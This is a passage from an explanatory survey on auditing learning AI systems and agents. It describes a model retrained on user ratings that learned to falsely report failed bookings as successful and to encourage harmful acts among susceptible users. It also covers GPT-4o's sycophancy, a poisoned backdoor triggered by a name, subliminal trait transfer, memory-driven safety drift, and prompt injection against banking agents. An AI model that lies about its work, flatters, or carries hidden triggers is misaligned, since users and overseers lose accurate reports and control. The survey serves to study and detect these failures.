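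Boumazouza and colleagues also warn that two features can each be irrelevant alone but decisive together, and that a provider could exploit this. Suppose the hiring program rejects anyone who is a woman or has an employment gap, and an applicant meets both conditions. Either is enough for rejection. If the vendor frees sex first, the search returns only the gap. The vendor then has a valid proof that the gap alone guaranteed the rejection, and the discrimination stays hidden. An auditor with access to the model can guard against this by running the search in several orders.

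### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, build the explanation into the decision. Three programs take part:

- Merlin selects a few features of a case to help Arthur classify it correctly.
- Morgana selects features to make Arthur choose the wrong class.
- Arthur sees only the selected features, without knowing who sent them, and answers with a class or "don't know".

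Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a private code. Suppose the sea and the sky each appear as often in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands. If Merlin sends the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, Arthur will always be right, although neither feature helps distinguish the classes. Morgana can exploit the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Training against Morgana therefore pushes Arthur to rely on features that do distinguish the classes.

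The guarantee concerns precision, the chance that another case containing the same selected features belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails with Merlin's features and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each measured on the class where it is worse. For two equally common classes,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s).

k is large if Morgana is much worse than Merlin at finding persuasive features. It is also large if features spread over many cases in one class are concentrated in a few cases of the other, because Morgana then has few chances to exploit them. With ε_c = 5% and ε_s = 2%, the guaranteed precision is 93% if k is 1, 78% if k is 10 and 44% if k is 50, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The theorem's weakness is that k cannot, in general, be estimated from data.

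Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a hostile provider could hide discrimination. They trained the system on census data to accept only men, let Merlin disclose one feature per person and penalised Merlin for disclosing sex. When they ignored Morgana, Merlin disclosed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature was disclosed. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, a moderate penalty no longer stopped Merlin from disclosing sex. A heavy penalty stopped Merlin, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

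An auditor could run her own Morgana against a company's Arthur, provided her Morgana is as good at searching as the company's Merlin. She would still have to look for features that can stand in for others. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both reveal a person's sex. When these features were included, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur the person's sex.

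On raw ImageNet photographs, the method was right only 35% of the time. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 67% by having Merlin select from named concepts that another model had extracted from the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76%. Morgana failed to produce a wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, but she was only one trained opponent, so this doesn't prove that every possible opponent would fail as often. Turan and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation and do not compute the bound. The guarantee also does not cover concept extraction, which may be wrong.

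### Exact answers for small policies

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain single actions of reinforcement learning policies. Their method describes each state by factors such as the agent's position, and defines a neighbour as a state that differs by one step in one factor. It computes two things:

- The robustness region is the set of states that can be reached from the current one, neighbour by neighbour, without the policy's action changing.
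- The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states in which the policy acts differently.

The search starts at the current state, queries the policy on each neighbour and goes no further wherever the action changes.

In Taxi, a game with 500 states, a trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger had a region of three states that differed only in the destination. This is as expected, since the destination does not affect whether the taxi can pick someone up. In another state, a half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and any single change to the state altered its action. The fully trained agent drove the right way, with a region of 125 states. An auditor could repeat the search at every checkpoint to see how the basis of a decision changes during training.

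The full search is exact for a deterministic policy with discrete states because it queries the policy itself rather than an approximation. The proof for the counterfactuals also requires every intermediate combination of factors to be a valid state, which is true in Taxi. A shortened search for larger problems still finds all the closest counterfactuals, but only part of the region. Both results depend on the factors the user chose and may include situations that never occur in play.

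### Which adversaries each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | Adversary covered | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified data attribution | An outsider who slightly alters the training data | Fixed dataset, nearly linear network, very small changes | Gradients for every example and the inverse of a large matrix | Final layer of a ResNet-18, 50,000 images |
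| Smoothed saliency map | An outsider who slightly alters the input | Fixed model, very small changes | 100 to 8,192 saliency maps per image | ResNet-152 and a vision transformer on ImageNet |
| Sufficient feature set | An outsider who alters the other features; a provider only if the auditor runs the search | Access to the weights in use, changes within the allowed range | Many queries, each exponential at worst | About 230,000 activation units |
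| Merlin-Arthur classifier | A provider that hides the basis of its decisions | A strong enough Morgana, favourable data | Joint training of three programs | Pairs of handwritten digits; ImageNet without the bound |
| STACHE | A provider, if the auditor can query the policy in use and chooses the factors | Deterministic policy, discrete states | One query per state visited | Taxi (500 states) and a 6×6 grid world |

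None of these methods relies on the agent's own account, so an agent that has learned to misdescribe itself can't corrupt them that way. But none of these studies tested a guarantee against an agent rewarded in training for misleading an examiner. A language-model agent may also act differently when a prompt looks like a test. A proof about a sufficient set would still hold for every input in its range, but verifiers can't yet handle networks as large as language models.

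Each guarantee applies to one version of a system, so an auditor of an agent like Composer would need new certificates every five hours. RISE is one of the two methods that Anani and colleagues recommend. Using it to produce a smoothed map of a single image takes 100 noisy copies with 6,000 random masks each, or 600,000 runs of the network per version.

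## Manipulation and bias that arise through learning

An agent that keeps learning can go wrong in ways that no certificate covers, sometimes without any attacker. Suppose the retailer's hiring program starts to favour graduates of one university. This could have happened in three different ways:

- An outsider manipulated what the program learned by feeding it false records of successful graduates.
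- The program learned to manipulate people. Recruiters approved more shortlists when its summaries played on loyalty to their old university, and approval was its reward.
- The program's decisions selected its future data. By chance it shortlisted a few more of these graduates, so it saw more of them succeed, and it never found out how the people it rejected would have done.

The rankings could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If false records caused the habit, the retailer can delete them. If the reward caused it, the habit will keep returning until the retailer changes the reward. If the program learns only from its own shortlists, it needs data from outside them.

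### What counts as manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation by an AI system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four criteria that a definition might use:

1. Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
2. Intent: one can understand the system as planning how its influence serves an objective. This makes no claim that the system has a mind.
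3. Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
4. Harm: the person would have been better off without the influence.

A recommender that shifts its users' tastes is a good test of these criteria. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated one in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste is a vector u, each item is a vector x, and the user's engagement with the item is u·x. At each step the recommender shows a list, the user picks an item, and their taste shifts slightly. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to satisfy.

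The researchers compared a recommender that maximises engagement at the next step with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. They scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
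|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scores best when judged by users' current tastes, which is the usual measure. But the items its users ended up choosing would have had negative value under the tastes they would otherwise have developed. The penalised version's good results in the last two columns are unsurprising, because its reward included all three scores.

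The long-run recommender clearly has an incentive to change a user's taste, because doing so now increases engagement later. The next-step recommender has no such incentive, but it still shifted tastes in the same direction by a smaller amount. An examiner who measured only the shift would therefore accuse both of manipulation.

Intent is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite the idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An examiner could test for this by changing which tastes are predictable, retraining the recommender and checking whether it steers users toward the new ones. The simulation did not include such a test, and its designers chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive.

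The simulation cannot show whether manipulation is covert, because its users adjust their tastes partly to suit what they expect to see. Real users see a list but not what the recommender left out. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is open.

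Whether the shift in tastes was harmful depends on the baseline. If the baseline is people's initial tastes, every change counts as a loss, including changes they would welcome. A baseline of random recommendations allows for natural change, but a chronological feed would be equally reasonable and might give a different answer. The long-run recommender therefore meets the first criterion and perhaps the second, while judging the other two requires facts about real people. An auditor can measure the incentive and the shift, but calling the shift harmful requires a value judgement.

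### How patrols create their own evidence

A bias can grow without any incentive to influence anyone. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Their simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day works as follows:

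1. Draw a ball and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The chance of a patrol in district A is thus A's share of the records. Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, every patrol finds exactly one incident, and each district starts with one record. The first six days might go like this:

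| Day | Records, A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Officer goes to | New records, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | 4 and 1 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 80% | B | 4 and 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 67% | A | 5 and 2 |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | 71% | A | 6 and 2 |

District A now has three-quarters of the records, although crime is equal in the two districts. A split at least this uneven is more likely than not. All seven possible splits after six days are equally likely in this urn, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is 4/7 and the chance of an even split is only 1/7.

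More data does not correct the error. Once the urn holds 1,000 records, another one changes A's share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the share settles close to its current value. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of records. If each district starts with one record, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If biased policing in the past left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's share will still average 60% in the long run. If an officer instead chose the district by tossing a coin each day, the records would approach an even split.

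The result is more extreme when the districts have different crime rates. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

Reports from residents help because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. They remove the drift when the districts have equal crime rates, but otherwise only reduce it. For example, if the crime rates are 10% and 20% and the system gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the lower-crime district gets 27% of patrols under the paper's formula instead of the correct 33%.

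To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose that the system learn from only some of the incidents that officers discover. The system keeps an incident from district A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and an incident from B with a probability equal to A's share. After day 6 in the example, A gets 75% of patrols and the system keeps 25% of the incidents discovered there, so A gains 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 records a day on average. B gains the same amount (0.25 × 0.75), and the shares drift back towards 50%. Without the correction, A would gain 0.75 records a day and B 0.25. When crime rates differ, the corrected gains are proportional to them. The system can also keep every record and give it less weight the more often patrols visit its district.

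In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but under the uncorrected urn model it eventually received all of them. With a corrective filter, its share approached 56.7%. The filter also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, though the program's predictions remained noisy.

The filter corrects only for where officers go. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers record the same share of what they see in every district. If officers record a larger share in one district, the filter preserves that bias. Every district must also keep some chance of a patrol, because no weighting can recover records that nobody collected. The retailer has the same problem with any group of applicants that its program never shortlists. The feedback loop still appears in more recent simulations. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and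 Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), patrols in a simulated Baltimore were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

### Learning from users' approval

A language model that learns from users' ratings has an incentive to influence people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

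In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model advised users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of them rated sound advice highly, but some approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

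Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original. Two attempted remedies partly backfired:

- Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores without reducing the harmful behaviour much, even when they made up 75% of the data.
- When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

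The model's written reasoning was no help either, as it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Later studies of real people support the premise that users reward some harmful responses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Claude and found that approval was above average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), experiment participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to return, although it made them less willing to repair a conflict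 with another person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

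The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment did not establish how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users, people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

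Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times article from the same investigation, adds that users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back daily.

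This case meets the incentive criterion, but there is no evidence that the model planned anything. It shows that learning can change an agent's character without the developer recognising the change, even when the developer controls the training and tests the result. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it still watched how often users returned as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, although a flattering model could also have a high return rate.

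### Training data that passes inspection

Outsiders can exploit the same ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false claims to everyone. Other attackers may plant false documents in the training data or tamper with an agent's memory. Two findings show the limits of the obvious defence, which is to inspect each record and discard the bad ones.

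In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a language model can pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. For example, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that one model can acquire another's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote, even though a reader who checked every sequence would find only numbers.

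Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), training on a model's paraphrases raised a preference for dolphins by 18.1 percentage points when the text contradicted that preference, nearly as much as the 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested.

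It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the network and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains every case.

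Unlike reading, data attribution doesn't depend on a record's meaning, but it gave mixed results as a filter when Weckbecker and colleagues tried three methods on three models. In the best case, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens were enough to transmit the full preference for dogs. The same method on the same model worked much less well for elephants. Scores for whole records were weak on one model and nearly useless on another.

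A record's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. Alone, these examples had no effect. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared and never otherwise. In a more worrying test, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under one set of instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%, with no real change under ordinary instructions.

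The researchers suggest that the contrast between the two kinds of data teaches the model when to show the behaviour. An examiner who trained a test model on only the suspicious batch would therefore have declared the batch harmless. LoRA cannot fully explain the effect, because Clarke and colleagues saw a similar one in a small image classifier after training all its weights.

Item-by-item checks failed in a similar way at OpenAI, where changes that looked good separately had a bad effect together, so the finished model has to be tested as a whole. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests two further checks that don't depend on a record's content: tracing where the data came from, and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits.

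### What makes these effects visible

A no-influence baseline estimates what would have happened without the agent's influence. In the simulated recommender, random recommendations revealed a shift in tastes that engagement figures had not shown. Police could create a similar baseline by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen districts and comparing what they find. For a model that learns from ratings or doubtful data, the baseline is a copy trained without them. Such a copy would help to show which part of the GPT-4o update caused the sycophancy, but only if someone measured sycophancy.

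Tracking results by group over time can reveal a growing bias, but only with the right measure. In the six-day example, a graph of total recorded crime would show a steadily widening gap between A and B, which would seem to confirm that A needs more patrols. A graph of incidents per patrol would show no difference, because officers found five incidents on five visits to A and one on their only visit to B. *FairSense* (2025) simulates such feedback loops over long periods to find unfairness that a single test would miss.

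As with the hiring program's error rates, an average can hide the harm. If Williams and colleagues' model had encouraged harmful behaviour in 80% of its conversations with the susceptible 2%, and in none of the others, the overall rate would have been 1.6%. But a company can plot separate curves for susceptible users and everyone else only if it knows who is susceptible, and customer databases don't record that.

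In a randomised holdout, a randomly chosen group of people keeps the old version of a system, or goes without it, so that any later difference must come from the new version. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigning X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. This shows that the feed influenced users but doesn't establish manipulation, since the experiment did not test for incentive or intent.

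Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change because, according to the University of St.Gallen, people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A holdout therefore has to begin before people use the system, since those who have already used it no longer provide a clean comparison.

OpenAI's A/B tests were also randomised, but they still missed the problem. They measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to what training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on them. A longer holdout could have caught the change if it had measured something outside the reward, such as whether users later regretted following the advice. It would have been less useful for detecting the problem in Williams and colleagues' model, because an effect on 2% of people barely changes an average.

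Tests that vary one fact about the user, like the one that changes an applicant's recorded sex, are better at finding targeted behaviour. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran such tests on 15 models acting as company assistants, some of which had instructions to promote a particular option. One message said that money was extremely tight, and its twin said that money was not an issue. The researchers calculated

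targeting = (rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer) − (rise for the other customer),

where each rise is the difference between having the instruction and not having it. Across nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation of financial strain by 10.4 percentage points more than in the matched messages. For distress the figure was 6.7 points, while customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

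These models were following instructions, so the figures do not measure learned manipulation. But an examiner could measure it by replacing the two instructions in the formula with "after the update" and "before the update". This would very probably have exposed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' model if the examiner had tested it with one user who sounded dependent and another who sounded independent. For GPT-4o, the examiner could have asked the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and counted how often the model agreed with both.

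Such tests count how often a model tries to exploit someone, not how often it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, using experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. The tests also miss any difference in behavior that depends on something the examiner didn't think to vary. The model that answered in German did so for one name, so an examiner who tried a hundred other names would have seen nothing unusual.

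## Agents that change through memory and learned skills

Models that learn from users' ratings or from poisoned data store what they learn in their weights, where nobody can read it. Many agents learn differently: their weights stay fixed, and they keep notes on past tasks that shape how they handle later ones. The cycle usually has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and receives feedback, such as a customer's rating or a test result.
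2. A language model, often the same one, turns the record of the attempt into a note.
3. The system saves the note.
4. When a similar task arrives, the system retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, compared three systems that learn this way:

| System | What it stores | How it updates | What it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
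| SkillOpt | A skill document | Edits the document after reviewing past attempts, and keeps the new version only if it passes a validation test | The document |
| Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) | Step-by-step workflows | Derives them from successful attempts | The complete workflow |
| ReasoningBank | Short lessons | Writes up to three per attempt, whether it succeeded or failed | The lessons from the most similar past attempt |

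These notes are ordinary text, so an examiner can read them and compare this month's file with last month's. They are also easier to correct than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that anyone can delete a harmful document, while there is no known reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from weights. But reading the notes shows only what the agent stored, not how they affect its behaviour.

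### Knowing what a note does

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by tampering with the memories of four learning systems. Some memories were full records of successful attempts, and others were lessons condensed from such records. Replacing the full records with records of unrelated tasks sharply reduced performance on most tasks. Garbling the condensed lessons or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually had little effect on performance.

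ReasoningBank stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. Apparently, having some text there helped, whatever it said. An examiner who read a sensible lesson and then saw the agent succeed could easily conclude, wrongly, that the lesson's content had helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, that models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved notes, and that the models' existing knowledge is often enough. But the tests mainly measured success, so they could miss a lesson that changed how the agent worked without changing how often it succeeded.

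A note can also have too much influence. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new problem used the same wording but came with an instruction not to double. The agent answered 122, although it identified 61 as the correct answer.

When an agent retrieves several memories at once, reading them may not show which one caused an action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but caused the agent to send payment details to an attacker. The researchers return the agent to the moment before the action, neutralise one memory and let the agent continue. If the harmful action disappears, that memory was responsible. This takes an extra run for every memory, so they also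 train a model to estimate the test results quickly while the agent is in use.

*MemCredit* (2026) identifies a limitation of removing one note at a time. If two notes contain the same necessary fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both look irrelevant. An examiner therefore also has to test notes in different combinations.

### Harmful drift without an attacker

An agent's notes can make it less safe even if nobody tampers with them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distill strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any strategies, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt.

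The researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, through 100 rounds of conversation and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

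The readable record was useful here because it pointed to a likely cause. However, the evidence comes from one simulated scenario with ten queries per test, and the order of events in a log does not prove causation. Restarting copies of the agent from round 50, with and without the high rating, would be stronger evidence. This would be far easier than the same test on a training run because it only requires a copy of the memory.

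The timing of changes also affects whether audits can catch them. When Shao and colleagues let models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so occasional tests could have revealed the trend. For the service agent, however, a test at round 50 did not indicate what would happen by round 60.

It can be just as hard to judge a learned procedure by reading it. In another experiment, an automatic search improved a coding agent's workflow. The final version looks harmless, as it generates three solutions independently and combines them, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the combining step could favour the most detailed solution, even when the extra detail made it more dangerous.

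Most newer models still have this problem. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models memories in which questionable actions had earned good feedback. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models responded unsafely 90–100% of the time, compared with 0–10% without the memories. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never responded unsafely in this or the other three settings. The sales results are less clear because most models often responded unsafely even without the memories.

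Both teams tried adding a safety instruction to the prompt. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the later tests, a similar instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in the sales cases but left it at 100% in customer service.

### An audit of banking agents

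Li and Zhu measured the benefits and risks of such learning in a simulated bank, where an agent can read transactions and files, make payments and change account details. Some tests included an indirect prompt injection, a hostile instruction planted in data that the agent may read. The agents learned only from tasks without attacks.

The researchers first checked the benchmark's own grading and found that 4 of its 16 task types could pass wrong results. They repaired three and dropped the fourth. They then wrote six variants of each remaining task type and ran the audit as follows:

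1. An agent without any notes attempted two variants of 11 task types, which produced 22 records.
2. SkillOpt, AWM and ReasoningBank each learned from an identical copy of these records, so differences between them could not come from different experience.
3. SkillOpt used a third variant for its validation test.
4. The last three variants stayed sealed until every system had finished learning and the researchers had frozen its notes.

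They ran the whole process three times, starting with new records each time, and call each run a lineage. The table gives averages over the three lineages. The main model was Qwen 3.7 Flash.

| Measure | No learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary tasks | 0.741 | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| Contact with hostile content | 0.820 | 0.943 | 0.802 |
| Attack success after contact | 0.605 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
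| Overall attack success | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.474 |
| Unauthorised account changes | 0.583 | 0.685 | 0.595 |

No attack succeeded without contact, so overall attack success is the product of the two rows above it:

- No learning: 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496
- SkillOpt: 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530
- ReasoningBank: 0.802 × 0.591 = 0.474

SkillOpt's agent was slightly better at resisting hostile instructions once it had read them. If contact had stayed at 0.820, overall attack success would have fallen to 0.820 × 0.562 = 0.461. Instead, contact increased enough to raise overall attack success.

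The likely reason is that the learned skills advised the agent to inspect the transaction history and any referenced files before acting. Those places also contained the attackers' instructions. The share of attacked runs in which the agent looked something up rose from 0.867 to 0.970. An examiner reading the advice would probably approve of it, and it may well have helped with ordinary tasks.

The last row of the table covers harm beyond the attacker's stated aim, such as a payment to the wrong person. The researchers measured it by replaying the correct actions from the same starting state and comparing the resulting accounts with the actual ones. SkillOpt's rate of such harm rose by 10.2 percentage points, three times the rise in its overall attack success.

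ReasoningBank improved more on ordinary tasks without increasing contact or attack success, so learning need not create this risk. Its lessons also did much better than generic text in the same position (a success rate of only 0.696). This seems to conflict with the result that meaningless symbols worked about as well as lessons. The results may differ because most of the banking tests were variants of tasks the agent had already practised, so its lessons were more specific. The generic text was also shorter than the real lessons, so the comparison is not exact.

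The averages hide large differences between lineages. The next table shows SkillOpt's change from the agent without learning, in percentage points.

| Measure | Lineage 1 | Lineage 2 | Lineage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary tasks | +11.1 | +15.6 | +2.2 |
| Contact with hostile content | +4.4 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Unauthorised account changes | +0.7 | +12.2 | +17.8 |
| Overall attack success | −7.4 | +7.3 | +10.4 |

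Attack success rose in only two of the three lineages, so the evidence for more contact with hostile content is stronger than the evidence for more successful attacks. Li and Zhu don't claim statistical significance. They studied one main model in one simulated bank, after a single round of learning. They also gave SkillOpt's skills to a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but even without the skills it met the hostile content in every attacked run, so contact could not rise.

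AWM's results show how badly a simple before-and-after test can mislead. The workflows contained formatting tags from another system. The agent copied that format and wrote its actions as text, which the bank's software could not execute, and in 70% of runs it used no tools at all. Its success on ordinary tasks fell to 0.319 and overall attack success fell to 0.195, which made the agent look less capable but much safer. When the researchers removed the tags and left the workflows' advice unchanged, ordinary success rose to 0.756 and attack success to 0.575, higher than without learning.

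### What a change record should hold

These cases suggest what a developer should record whenever an agent adds or changes a note, workflow or skill:

| Field | What it should hold | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The attempts and older notes behind the change, and whether those attempts succeeded | One high rating for a refund apparently changed the service agent's behaviour |
| Author | The person, or the agent, session and model version, that wrote it | Several agents may share one memory |
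| Approval | Who or what accepted the change, which tests it passed and what it may influence | SkillOpt's validation used ordinary tasks, so it could not reveal the extra contact with hostile content |
| Uses | Every task that retrieved the note, the actions that followed, and the model and tools involved | AWM's workflows had opposite effects on ordinary success with and without the tags |
| Undo | The previous version, and everything later derived from the new one | A harmful lesson can survive in other notes |

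The source field should record when a lesson came from a failed attempt, because such lessons may affect later performance. ReasoningBank completed 93.1% of ordinary tasks when it retrieved lessons from successful attempts and 64.7% when it retrieved lessons from failures. Li and Zhu caution that the tasks where it retrieved lessons from failures may simply have been harder.

Approval to store a note should be separate from approval to act on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, treats this distinction as central. An agent may reasonably save a web page's claim that an invoice is due, but saving it should not authorise a payment. The survey describes a test, AuthMem-Bench, in which structured labels recorded how much authority each stored claim had. The labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases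 and barely changed success on authorised tasks. Stating the source in ordinary prose helped less.

Parts of such a record already exist in commercial products. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, and lets developers restore earlier versions. Every change creates a permanent version, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Developers can redact old content, which protects privacy but may remove evidence that an auditor needs. A version history does not show how a memory affects the agent's behaviour, so the developer has to add test results.

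The record must also cover every place where the agent stores what it learns. Liu and colleagues found that agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, saved information in new text files, logs, Python code, skill files and the file that defines the agent's core behaviour. An auditor who checked only the memory folder would miss most of these.

### Undoing a learned skill

A developer can delete a single note or restore the whole memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (2026) takes the second approach, with a system that finds the right earlier version from a plain-language description. For the service agent, restoring the memory to its state at round 50 would remove the refund lesson and everything derived from it, but also any useful lessons from later rounds. Deleting only the refund lesson would keep the useful ones but might leave copies of the same idea in other notes, and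 neither approach would recover the refunds already paid.

Chen and colleagues report on SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns poisoned records into a skill. A safety check caught 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the resulting skills. After researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through the skill still succeeded. Undoing a change therefore requires a list of everything the agent derived from it. The agent has to keep that list as it learns, because summarising often removes the signs of where an idea came from.

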